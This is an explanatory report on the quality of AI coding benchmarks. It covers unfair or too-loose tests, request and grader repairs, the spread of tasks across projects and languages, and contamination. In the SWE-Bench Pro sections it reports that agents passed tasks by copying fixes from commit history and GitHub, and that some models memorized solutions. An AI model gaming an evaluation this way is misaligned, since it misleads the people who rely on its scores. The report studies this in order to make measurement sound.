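OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. The largest disagreement was over low-coverage tests, which were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both may have missed flaws. But the engineers knew they were looking at suspicious tasks, which may have made them stricter.

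Scale AI later worked with Reflection AI on a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. They changed or dropped 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). For 223 of those, the only task-specific change was to the files that run the tests or read the results, so 66% is not the share that were unfair. The most common fault in the tasks themselves was a requirement left out of the request, which *SWE-Bench Pro V2* counts as the main problem in 141 of the 731 tasks (19%).

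### How models reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so the best model must have passed some of the 30% of tasks judged to be broken. A score of 80.3% means it solved 587 of the 731 tasks. The agent-assisted review rejected 200 tasks and left 531, so the model must have passed at least 56 of the rejected ones. By the same calculation, it must have passed at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers rejected.

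Low-coverage tests partly explain this, because they make a broken task easier to pass. They were the main problem in about 30 tasks according to one review and 69 according to the other.

An agent can also pass an overly strict test by making the same choice as the original programmer. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes four tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests require a specific choice that the request leaves open, such as an exact error message or the order of a list. Nearly all of the top agents still passed them. Agents are trained on a great deal of code, so their choices probably match those of many programmers.

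Some agents passed tasks by copying the fix instead of working it out. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June 2026 because some models had copied the fix from the project's commit history. During the work on *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, one frontier model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. When the testers blocked access to the site, it still passed only 237 of those 351.

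SWE-bench Verified shows the same pattern. Claude Opus 5 resolved 97% of the benchmark's tasks in Vals AI's tests, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers had called extremely difficult or impossible. It may have guessed some of these correctly, but OpenAI also found that models had memorized some of the solutions.

### Why flaws gather among the unsolved tasks

Even a small share of broken tasks can account for many of a strong model's failures. Suppose 50 of 500 tasks are broken. This 10% is realistic, since *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cites an inspection of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, in which 10% of the issues lacked information that the agent needed. A model that solves 80% of the 450 sound tasks fails 90 of them. If it solves 10% of the broken tasks, it fails 45 of those, which is a third of its 135 failures.

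In general, if a share $b$ of the tasks is broken, and a model solves a share $s$ of the sound tasks and $r$ of the broken ones, the broken share of its failures is

$$\frac{b(1-r)}{b(1-r)+(1-b)(1-s)}.$$

As models improve, $s$ rises and the broken tasks make up more of what is left. The next table keeps $b$ and $r$ at 10%:

| Sound tasks solved | Failures on sound tasks | Failures on broken tasks | Broken share of failures |
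|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 225 | 45 | 17% |
| 80% | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 95% | 22.5 | 45 | 67% |
| 99% | 4.5 | 45 | 91% |

With a strong enough model, a filter that keeps only failed tasks can therefore keep mostly broken ones.

Aggarwal and Hu measured this effect on SWE-bench Verified. They had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's request and tests without the reference solution. Each model scored the task from 1 to 4 on whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. A score of 3 or 4 means that some correct fix would fail, and a task was flagged only if both models scored it that high. The pair flagged 89% of the tasks that human reviewers had found too strict and 4% of those known to be fair.

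The pair flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro. In Verified, it flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions to the public leaderboard had solved, and 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of the submissions had solved. On average, the submissions resolved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest, which implies that nearly two-thirds of their failures were on flagged tasks.

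The two models might have flagged tasks that are hard for other reasons. To check, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed them, and 61% now passed.

Loosening any test lets more patches pass, so Aggarwal and Hu also had the model loosen tests in 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. In those tasks, 29% of the patches that had failed now passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the patches they inspected were incomplete. Some of the 61% that passed in the flagged tasks are probably wrong too, but the gap between the flagged and unflagged tasks is strong evidence that many flagged tests reject good solutions.

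It is less clear how much such flaws affect the ranking of agents. Ding's October 2026 audit of unstated names found that units of work that depended on one failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for the others, but the ranking of agents stayed the same. Part of the gap in failure rates may reflect difficulty, since larger changes tend to introduce more names.

Aggarwal and Hu calculated that 28 of the top 30 submissions would change rank, by up to ten places, if every patch that passed the loosened tests counted as a success. Each submission would gain between 33 and 60 tasks. The largest and smallest gains differ by 5.4 percentage points, so only agents with similar scores could change order. That difference is an upper limit, because some of those patches are wrong.

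### Patches that pass but should not

Tests that accept incorrect solutions are harder to notice, because people investigate successes less closely than failures. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. An agent can break a feature that other files test and still get credit for solving the issue.

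*SWE-ABS* (2026) looks for such gaps automatically. It adds tests for code that the existing tests do not reach, then generates plausible but wrong patches and writes tests that catch them. It strengthened the tests for 50.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 64.7% of those in SWE-Bench Pro, so harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests.

The stronger tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 Verified submissions. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 46 used the wrong logic and worked only on the cases in the original tests, while 29 fixed only part of the problem. But a generated test can also be too strict, so a builder has to check each one against the request.

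METR instead had four maintainers review 265 patches that had passed the tests. The patches came from five models between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and would have merged only 68% of them, although the projects had merged them all. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, merge rates were still 24 percentage points below test scores on average, and roughly half of the passing patches would not have been merged.

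The maintainers' reasons included poor style, breaking other features and failing to fix the reported problem. A complaint about style doesn't show that the tests missed a bug, so the gap overstates how often the tests accept incorrect code. The agents also had no chance to respond to the review, which a human contributor would have had.

METR also gave the maintainers 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. The maintainers found a valid patch for only one of those issues. This seems to contradict OpenAI's audit, but with so small a sample, the result is consistent with a true rate as high as 18%. OpenAI also looked only at tasks that o3 struggled with, where flaws should be most common. The maintainers also judged whether they would merge a patch, a stricter standard than whether it fixes the issue.

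### Repairing the request

A builder who finds a mismatch can change the request, change the tests or drop the task. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Scale AI and Reflection AI mostly changed the requests rather than the tests. They required each request to state any behaviour that the reference solution adds and a test checks, but not how to implement it.

One task, from the security scanner Vuls, asks the agent to write code that lists the applications on a Mac. When an application's name is unreadable, the test requires the code to return `Sample`, but agents' code returned `Sample.app`, which was a reasonable reading of the original request. The revised request includes an instruction to remove the extension. No agent had solved the task before this change, and all five that attempted the revised version solved it.

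To check an edit, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the new request. The edit stayed only if that solution passed the hidden tests. The team's 23 engineers spent 404 hours examining 200 flagged tasks, about two hours per task, which is far less than writing a new task takes. They dropped tasks whose tests depended on how the original programmer happened to write the code, because including those details in the request would have revealed the solution.

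The repaired set has 642 tasks, and Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% of them. One group of 27 tasks with repaired requests includes 18 that no tested agent solved in the old version. All the frontier agents now solve 15 of those 18. For these tasks at least, much of the apparent difficulty came from missing information. The repairs made the benchmark fairer, but it now barely distinguishes between the best agents.

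Detailed requests also make tasks less realistic. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* treats solving an original issue and solving an edited specification as different conditions, and recommends that builders report where any added details came from. Scores can differ greatly between the two, as they did when SWE-Bench Pro was tried without its added requirements.

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) looks for the smallest addition that makes a task fair. It proposes revealing a new name only if the solution defines it and the tests use it, or the tests define it and the solution uses it. For each such name, the agent also learns which file it belongs in and what inputs it takes, but not how the code should work. In the Pylint task, this would reveal `get_annotation`.

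The rule adds 1.2 names per task on average for a set of 131 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, while a policy modelled on SWE-Bench Pro's own hints adds 17.2. Two models attempted the tasks once under each policy:

| Names revealed | GPT 5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 8.4% |
| Only those shared by solution and tests | 69.5% | 13.0% |
| All those in the broad policy | 72.5% | 22.1% |

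GPT 5.6 Luna gained mostly from the few names that the tests use, while DeepSeek V4 Flash gained more from the names that the tests never check. The unchecked names can't have prevented an unfair failure, so they probably helped by suggesting how the original programmer had organised the solution.

Descriptions of behaviour can reveal even more. One task is to write a function that picks a language setting for the automation tool Ansible. The full hint gives the system command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise, and is 13 times as long as the minimal hint.

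Builders can also have models check whether a request is adequate. For *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), three models from different developers had to agree that each request covered everything the hidden tests needed without specifying the internal design. The benchmark includes 575 "hard but fair" requests, which no blind attempt had solved but the models found adequate.

However, the three reviewers could see the hidden tests, and someone who knows the answer can easily read it into an ambiguous sentence. The blind solutions in SWE-Bench Pro V2 are therefore better evidence that a request is clear. But they are more expensive, and the engineer may fail a very hard task for reasons unrelated to its wording.

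### Repairing the grader

Changing the tests keeps the original request and so preserves more of the real job, but the new tests may accept wrong solutions. Aggarwal and Hu required every loosened test set to fail on the unfixed code and pass with the reference solution, but this doesn't show that the tests are strict enough. One of their loosened tests for Pylint accepts any absolute path that contains the program's name, so it would pass a solution that returned the wrong path `/tmp/pylint`.

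In FrontierCode, a model adapts some of the hidden tests to each agent's code, so the score depends on that model's judgement. Aggarwal and Hu's results suggest how much a model's judgement can vary. GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly flagged 18% of the tasks known to be fair, while Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged 4%. When Aggarwal and Hu reran both models with identical instructions, the joint verdict changed on 6 of 138 tasks.

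If a model loosens the tests once, before the benchmark's release, people can inspect the result and every agent is graded on the same tests. If the model instead adapts the tests to each patch during grading, nobody can review all its changes in advance. Builders can still try this grader on control patches, including plausible but wrong solutions, to estimate how often it accepts bad work. They should also check whether the model favours code from its own developer's agents, since it may rate their choices as more natural.

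## Spreading tasks over projects, languages and kinds of work

A set of hard, fair tasks can still give a misleading score if most of them are alike. Builders can vary the project, the programming language, the type of software, the kind of change and the wording of the request, but a set that is broad in one of these ways can be narrow in another.

### Counting projects by their share of the tasks

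SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 tasks unevenly from 12 projects. *SWE-ABS* counts among them 231 tasks from Django, 75 from SymPy, 44 from Sphinx, 34 from Matplotlib and 32 from scikit-learn, but only two from seaborn and one from Flask. An agent that improves by 10 percentage points on Django alone gains 4.6 points overall, while one that goes from failing every seaborn and Flask task to solving them all gains 0.6.

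The effective number of projects takes these differences into account. If project $k$ supplies a share $q_k$ of the tasks, it is

$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_k q_k^2}.$$

Twelve projects with equal numbers of tasks would give 12. SWE-bench Verified gives 3.9, so its tasks are about as concentrated as if they were split evenly among four projects.

Limiting how many tasks each project contributes corrects the imbalance better than weighting the 12 projects' scores equally, which would make Flask's single task count as much as all 231 from Django. Deng and colleagues allow no more than 100 tasks per project in SWE-Bench Pro. The public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects, so under that cap its effective number of projects must be between 7.5 and 11.

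Other builders use many more projects. *SWA-Bench*, a set of Python applications from *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025), has 535 tasks from 44 projects, and its effective number of projects is 22.8. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* has 100 tasks from 87 projects, so its effective number is between 35 and 79, depending on how the 13 tasks beyond the first from each project are distributed.

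### Why a second task from the same project adds less

Tasks from one project share a file layout, a test system and many conventions, so knowledge gained on one helps with the next. In *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, Shepard and Albrecht (2026) had a model practise on invented bugs in each of the 12 SWE-bench projects and turn the lessons into a note of up to 3,000 characters per project. The same model resolved 33.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with these notes and 25.5% without guidance. The practice bugs were separate from the benchmark's tasks, but advice such as which tests to run for a given subsystem still helped.

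Let $r$ be the correlation between an agent's results on two tasks from the same project. If every project supplies $m$ tasks, the variance of the score is larger than it would be for independent tasks by a factor called the design effect:

$$D=1+(m-1)r.$$

Dividing the number of tasks by $D$ gives the number of independent tasks that would produce an equally precise score. If $r$ is 0.05, an agent that solves half the tasks has resolve rates that vary across projects with a standard deviation of about 11 points. SWE-Bench Pro has an average of 66.5 public tasks per project, so $D$ would be $1+65.5\times0.05=4.3$. Its 731 public tasks would then give a score about as precise as 170 independent tasks, and the standard error for that agent would be 3.8 points, compared with 1.8 if all 731 tasks were independent.

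When projects contribute different numbers of tasks, $m$ becomes the number of tasks divided by the effective number of projects. For SWE-bench Verified, $m$ is 129, compared with a simple average of 42 tasks per project.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Projects | Effective number of projects | Equivalent independent tasks if $r=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 12 | 3.9 | 67 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public part | 731 | 11 | 7.5 to 11 | 126 to 171 |
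| SWA-Bench | 535 | 44 | 22.8 | 252 |
| *ExpertCrowd-SWE* | 100 | 87 | 35 to 79 | 92 to 99 |

On this assumption, the 100 tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* provide more information about software in general than the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. However, only 17 people wrote the 100 tasks. If tasks by the same author also had a correlation of 0.05, the 100 would be about as informative as 80 independent ones.

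The results depend heavily on $r$. SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks would be equivalent to about 440 independent tasks if $r$ were 0.01, but only about 97 if it were 0.10. Deng and colleagues found that in some projects no model resolved more than 10% of the tasks, while in others certain models resolved over 50%. That spread is consistent with an $r$ of 0.05 or higher.

Adding tasks from the same projects soon stops helping. A benchmark drawn from $K$ equally large projects is equivalent to at most $K/r$ independent tasks, which is 220 for 11 projects. Doubling SWE-Bench Pro to 1,462 tasks from the same projects would raise its equivalent number of independent tasks from 171 to about 192, while spreading the existing 731 tasks over 22 projects would raise it to 280.

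This correction matters when someone wants to generalise the results to other software. Someone who only wants to know how an agent does on those 11 projects can count all 731 tasks. Comparisons between agents are also less affected, because a project that is equally hard for both agents doesn't change the gap between their scores.

### Programming languages

SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified contain only Python tasks. Multi-SWE-bench applied the same format to Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++. It has 1,632 tasks from 39 projects, according to the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025). *SWE-Replay* (2026) describes SWE-bench Multilingual as having 300 tasks in nine languages, including Ruby and PHP. SWE-PolyBench, from 2025, is another multilingual benchmark.

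Some newer benchmarks cover one language in more depth. *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (2026) introduces Rust-SWE-bench, which has 500 Rust tasks from 34 projects. SWE-bench Multilingual has 43 Rust tasks from seven projects, and Multi-SWE-bench has 239 from ten.

Scores can fall sharply outside Python. Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Kozuchi Agent*, ran one agent with the same 27-billion-parameter model on two benchmarks, making eight attempts at each task and selecting one. The agent resolved 74.8% of the Python tasks in SWE-bench Verified but 32.0% of the 128 Java tasks in Multi-SWE-bench.

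The agent ranked 12th of 135 submissions on the Python benchmark and 4th of 42 on the Java one, roughly the top tenth both times, so its lower Java score doesn't show that it is much worse at Java. The Java tasks are evidently hard for other agents too. Bahrami and colleagues also attribute some of the remaining failures to problems with the Java evaluation software, and OpenAI's screening had already removed many unfair Python tasks.

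Task size also differs. The average fix in Rust-SWE-bench changes 139.9 lines across 9.8 files, compared with 14.3 lines across 1.25 files in SWE-bench Verified. An agent equally good at Rust and Python would still score lower on the Rust set.

Test quality may also vary by language, and looser tests make a language look easier. *SWE-ABS* found gaps in the tests for 75% of the Python tasks it examined in SWE-Bench Pro, 63% of the Go tasks, 62% of the JavaScript tasks and 18% of the TypeScript tasks. There were only 11 TypeScript tasks, though, and the tool may be worse at finding gaps in that language. Test quality also varies between projects in the same language. Among the ten SWE-bench Verified projects with more than two tasks, the share of tasks whose tests have gaps ranges from 28% for scikit-learn to 82% for Astropy.

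If languages differed consistently in difficulty, different benchmarks should rank them alike. On SWE-Bench Pro, Deng and colleagues found that most models did better in Go and Python than in JavaScript and TypeScript. But Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark of questions, test writing and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), report a different order:

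| Language | Tasks | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.3 Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 84 | 51.6% | 45.0% | 45.8% |
| TypeScript and JavaScript | 56 | 50.9% | 49.9% | 50.9% |
| Go | 106 | 40.4% | 42.8% | 29.9% |
| C and C++ | 38 | 17.5% | 24.1% | 17.5% |

In SWE Atlas, all three models score highest or close to highest on TypeScript and JavaScript, and well below that on Go. The reversal suggests that the choice of projects and tasks matters as much as the language. All three also score far lower on C and C++, which is harder to explain by that choice, but the benchmark's 284 tasks come from 18 projects, so each language can have only a few projects.

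In extreme cases, all of a benchmark's tasks in a language come from one project, so the results can't separate the effect of the language from that of the project. *MemTrace* (2026) lists the contents of SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of longer sequences of changes. All 12 of its Java milestones come from Dubbo, all 18 TypeScript milestones from element-web and all 12 Python milestones from scikit-learn.

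A builder who wants to measure agents' skill in different programming languages would need tasks of similar size, with equally good tests, from several projects in each language. Even then, an agent's rank against other agents is a safer measure of its skill in a language than its raw score, because all the agents face the same tasks.

### Types of software

Most of the projects in SWE-bench are for data science, scientific computing, web development or programming itself. SWE-Bench Pro adds consumer apps and business software. SWE-Bench Mobile covers phone apps, but all 50 of its tasks come from one app, so it has the same problem as SWE-Milestone's Java tasks.

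A benchmark can draw on many projects and still cover a narrow range of work. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* has 87 projects, but Toptal recruited its authors in four areas: compilers, back-end systems and networking, databases, and infrastructure. These areas leave little room for visual interfaces, games or scientific software.

Domain labels can also hide an uneven spread of tasks across projects. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) sorts its projects by domain. In its AI and machine learning group, three projects supply 164 tasks, while at least ten others supply one or two each. The group also includes Freqtrade, a program for trading cryptocurrency, so the domain names alone aren't a reliable guide to what each group contains.

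### Kinds of work

In SWE-bench Verified, 87% of tasks are bug fixes, 9% add features and 4% are refactorings, according to an Amazon analysis that Brand and Denain cite. They say small bug fixes dominate because of how builders filter pull requests, and note that human screening also removes loosely defined work.

SWE Atlas, from Scale AI, covers work that leaves no bug fix behind. Its 284 tasks fall into three groups, each with its own grading:

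- In 124 tasks, the agent answers a question about how a codebase works, usually by running the program and observing it. A language model checks the answer against a list of required points.
- In 90 tasks, it writes tests for existing code. The tests must pass on the working code and fail after the grader replaces the relevant functions with empty ones. A model also checks that they cover the required cases.
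- In 70 tasks, it refactors code. The project's tests must still pass, and a model checks that the agent did the reorganisation and removed the old code.

One task involves the function that processes incoming mail in paperless-ngx, a program for archiving documents. The grader replaces the function's contents with a line that always returns 0. GPT-5.4 wrote a test with messages that the program had already processed, for which 0 is the correct result, so the test also passed on the broken function. The reference solution tests cases with a visible effect, such as deleting messages from a mailbox.

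The refactoring results show why a new kind of work may need a new grader. If only the tests counted, every model would pass 60 to 80% of these tasks. The models actually score much lower because they often leave old code behind or miss some of the places that need to change.

Models that look similar on one kind of work can be far apart on another. Raghavendra and colleagues ran eight models with the same simple scaffold, including these five:

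| Model | Questions | Test writing | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.0% | 43.3% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.3% | 40.0% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.5% | 29.8% | 34.0% |
| GLM 5 | 20.5% | 28.7% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2% | 30.3% | 10.0% |

Gemini 3 Flash ranked fourth of the eight models at writing tests but last at the other two kinds of work. Its rank on a benchmark with only one kind of work would therefore depend heavily on which kind that was.

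SWE Atlas still lacks infrastructure, networking and most security work. Cognition added security patches and performance improvements to FrontierCode 2.0. SWE-Perf consists of 140 performance tasks mined from nine Python projects. Security is harder to grade than most work because a small oversight can leave a system open to attack even when every ordinary test passes.

### What the mix should represent

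Whether a benchmark has too many bug fixes depends on what it is meant to represent. A company choosing an agent wants tasks that resemble its own work. A researcher tracking progress may prefer the hardest tasks, even if they are rare. Someone studying AI's effect on jobs might weight tasks by the hours programmers spend on them.

How a benchmark weights different kinds of work can change which model ranks first. On SWE Atlas, with each model running in its developer's own scaffold, GPT-5.4 scores 40.8% on questions, 44.4% on test writing and 44.3% on refactoring, while Claude Opus 4.7 scores 40.3%, 38.5% and 48.6%. If each kind of work counts equally, GPT-5.4 leads 43.2% to 42.5%. If refactoring counts for half and the others for a quarter each, Claude Opus 4.7 leads 44.0% to 43.4%. Both gaps are well within the margin of error, but a change in weights can also reverse larger ones.

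Builders who publish a separate score for each kind of work let readers apply their own weights. If an agent scores $s_k$ on work of kind $k$, and that kind makes up a share $w_k$ of the reader's work, the relevant score is $\sum_k w_k s_k$. Reweighting can't make up for a shortage of tasks. Only about 45 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are features. If a reader makes features count for half the score, the standard error for an agent that solves half of each kind rises from 2.2 to 3.9 percentage points, the same as for an unweighted set of 164 tasks.

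Records of real use can help builders decide how much weight to give each kind of work. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) studied SWE-chat, a public collection of over 6,000 sessions between programmers and coding agents, and kept 718 opening requests that asked for a change to software. Its percentages imply that between 46% and 64% of these were bug fixes, far below the 87% in SWE-bench Verified. But people who share their sessions may not be typical. They also choose what to ask based on what agents can already do, so a benchmark that copied current use exactly would have few examples of work that programmers don't yet trust to agents.

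Most professional programmers work on private code, which may have less documentation, fewer tests and more unwritten rules than a popular public project. Deng and colleagues tested models on 276 SWE-Bench Pro tasks from 18 private codebases that they bought from startups. GPT-5 resolved 25.9% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the private ones. The rate fell from 22.7% to 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.1, and from 17.6% to 9.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

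This is some evidence that public scores overstate how well models do on company code. However, the public runs had a limit of $2 per task, and the paper doesn't give a cost limit for the private ones. The private tasks may also be harder in themselves, or models may have seen some of the public code in training. Startups' code may differ from the older, larger systems at a bank or an airline.

The age of the tasks also matters. Brand and Denain report that half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier, which means many tasks involve Python versions that few new projects use. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, 82 of the 100 tasks start from code committed in August or September 2026.

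### How people word their requests

People write issues in public projects for strangers, so the issues tend to be formal and complete. Requests to coding agents tend to be less detailed and more casual. Kim and colleagues found that 88% of the real user requests in SWE-chat only named the problem or the desired feature, sometimes with a detail such as a link, compared with 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. The other benchmark tasks add information such as the steps to reproduce a bug or the behaviour the user expects. The study also found that 87% of the real requests are casual in tone, while 94% of the benchmark requests are formal.

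The requests differ less in length. Those in SWE-chat average 1,427 characters, and the averages for four popular benchmarks range from 1,672 to 2,776. Shortening every issue would therefore not make a benchmark realistic if the issues still contained the wrong information.

*RealSWE* used GPT-5.4 to sort the sentences of each issue by the type of information they contain, then rewrite them in a casual style. The code, tests and reference solution stayed the same. The benchmark has 381 tasks, each in several versions. In the version that matches real requests, about three-quarters of the tasks state only the problem or the feature.

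All seven models did worse with realistic requests, by an average of 6.4 points:

| Model | Original request | Realistic request | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 |
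| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 |

MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second. Kim and colleagues treat this as a meaningful change and report a shift of 3.7 points relative to Qwen3.7 Plus, but the shift is only 1.5 points when calculated from the scores in their table. MiMo now leads Qwen by half a point, which is less than the variation between runs. The evidence that wording lowers scores is much stronger than the evidence that it changes how models rank.

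In further experiments with four of the models, removing the expected behaviour from a bug report lowered the resolve rate by 8.0 points on average. Removing the reproduction steps, the details of the user's system and other extras lowered it by only 1.8 points in total. For new features, removing the reason for the request lowered it by 3.4 points. The casual style had no significant effect on its own.

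Some of the drop may come from unfair grading, because the tests can require behaviour that the shortened request no longer describes. The agents also couldn't ask questions, although they could in a real session. The experiment didn't include the strongest models, which may be better at working out what a user wants.

A builder who wants realistic requests therefore has to choose tests that suit them. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* pairs short requests with graders that mostly check visible behaviour, and FrontierCode 2.0 uses informal requests with a maintainer's criteria. *RealSWE* uses both a sparse and a detailed version of each request, which measures how much an agent depends on the details. This requires more runs but no new containers or solutions.

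### What each added group costs

Adding projects and languages takes more resources than changing the wording of tasks because each needs working environments. SWE-bench Verified takes up 130 gigabytes, according to *SWE-Replay*. The public part of SWE-Bench Pro, which has four languages and larger projects, takes up 2.3 terabytes, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. That is about 12 times as much storage per task.

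Survey statisticians have a formula for balancing such costs against the overlap between tasks from one project. If setting up a project costs $c_p$ and each task from it costs a further $c_t$, the number of tasks per project that gives the most precise score for the money is

$$m^*=\sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_t}\cdot\frac{1-r}{r}}.$$

If $r$ is 0.05 and setting up a project costs ten times as much as a task, the best number of tasks per project is about 14. SWE-Bench Pro's average of 66 would be best only if setting up a project cost as much as about 230 tasks. When experts write the tasks, the tasks are the main expense. If setting up a project costs a tenth as much as a task, the formula gives 1.4 tasks per project, close to the ratio in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*.

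Each language also needs reviewers who know its conventions and can tell whether a test is fair. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* covers 11 languages and has 17 authors, so some languages may depend on one person's judgement.

Adding languages without adding tasks leaves few tasks in each language. *MemTrace* lists DeepSWE as having 34 tasks in Python, 35 in TypeScript and 34 in Go, but only five each in JavaScript and Rust. If an agent has a 70% chance of solving each Rust task, its score on the five has a standard error of 20 points. A benchmark needs about 190 independent tasks per language to estimate the gap between two languages to within 10 points, or more than 1,700 tasks for nine languages.

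Small groups are less of a problem for the total score. Five Rust tasks from five projects make the set slightly more varied, even though they are too few to draw conclusions about agents' performance in Rust. A builder with a few hundred tasks can spread them over many projects and languages, report a total score for the whole set, and publish separate scores only for the two or three groups that are large enough.

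## How contamination happens and how it is detected

Because benchmark tasks come from public projects, a model's training data may include the code around a task, the finished fix or the task itself. Developers of closed models rarely disclose their training data, so researchers have to infer contamination from what a model can recall, from the dates of the tasks and the model, or from how the model's score changes when they alter the tasks.

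### Degrees of exposure

A model's training data may include several kinds of material about a task. The table lists them roughly from least to most revealing, along with the information each would give an agent working on the Django username task.

| Material | What it gives the agent |
|---|---|
| The project's code up to the base commit | Where the two validators are, and the old pattern |
| Later versions and release notes | The corrected pattern, without a link to the bug report |
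| The issue and its discussion | The symptom, the cause and Grosse's proposed pattern |
| The pull request | The exact two-line change and the new tests |
| The benchmark's own files | The request, solution and tests in one record, under the task's label |

The agent receives the old code and the issue during the test, so having seen them before mainly saves it some searching. But material from after the fix can give it an answer that a programmer in the same position wouldn't have.

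Contamination probably happens most often through later versions of a project's code. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He et al., 2026) points out that model developers train on recent copies of public projects, partly so that models don't suggest functions that no longer exist. A fix usually stays in the code for years, so training data can include it without including the pull request. *BenchChecker* found all 12 projects from SWE-bench Verified and 78.9% of its fixes in The Stack v2, a very large public collection of code for training.

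Even a project's release notes may give an agent information it needs to pass a task. The tests for the Django task django__django-14725 require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django 4.1 did add it, and OpenAI concludes that the model had information from the release notes.

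GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If exposure explained all 31, it would have added 6.2 percentage points to the model's score on the 500 tasks.

### How exposure changes a score

Suppose a model has seen a share $c$ of the tasks. If it solves a share $p_s$ of the tasks it has seen and $p_u$ of the others, its score is

$$S=c\,p_s+(1-c)\,p_u.$$

If a model was trained on 20% of a benchmark's tasks and solves 90% of those and 50% of the rest, it scores $0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.5=0.58$. It would rank above a model that was trained on none of the tasks and solves 55% of them, although the second model may be better at programming.

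The 8-point difference between 58% and 50% equals the inflation only if the seen and unseen tasks are equally hard. If the seen tasks are easier, and the model would have solved 70% of them without any exposure, its overall score would have been 54%, so exposure added 4 points. In general, if $q$ is the share of seen tasks that the model would have solved anyway, the inflation is $c(p_s-q)$. Nobody can observe $q$ directly, and most detection methods estimate only $c$.

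### Naming the faulty file from the issue alone

A model that has never seen a project's code should struggle to say which file contains a bug. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic only an issue and the project's name, and asked for the path of the file to change. An answer was correct if it exactly matched a file in the reference solution. Some issues mention a path or an import, so the paper also reports separate scores for the issues that mention neither. The table shows averages over the ten models.

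| Source of the tasks | Tasks | All issues | Issues without a path or import |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 67% | 59% |
| The rest of SWE-bench (a sample) | 200 | 64% | 57% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 217 | 50% | 39% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 245 | 50% | 37% |

OpenAI's o3 did best on SWE-bench Verified, with 76%. Liang and colleagues see two kinds of memory in these results, one of individual tasks and one of the 12 SWE-bench projects as a whole. The averages support the first much better. Models with special knowledge of those projects should have done better on newer issues from them than on issues from other popular projects, but the two averages are almost the same.

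Even the first conclusion is only one possible explanation for the results. Projects move and rename files, so a model that learned an older layout will give an outdated path for a newer issue without having memorized any task. OpenAI's screening also removed vague issues from SWE-bench Verified, which makes the right files easier to guess. A programmer who uses Django every day could name the right file for many of these bugs, so the test detects general familiarity with a project as well as exposure to a fix.

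Knowing which file to edit saves an agent work. According to *RepoMirage* (2026), more than 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified need edits to only one file, and GPT-5 inspected a single file in 53.8% of the tasks it solved. But an agent without this knowledge can often find the file by searching the code for words from the issue.

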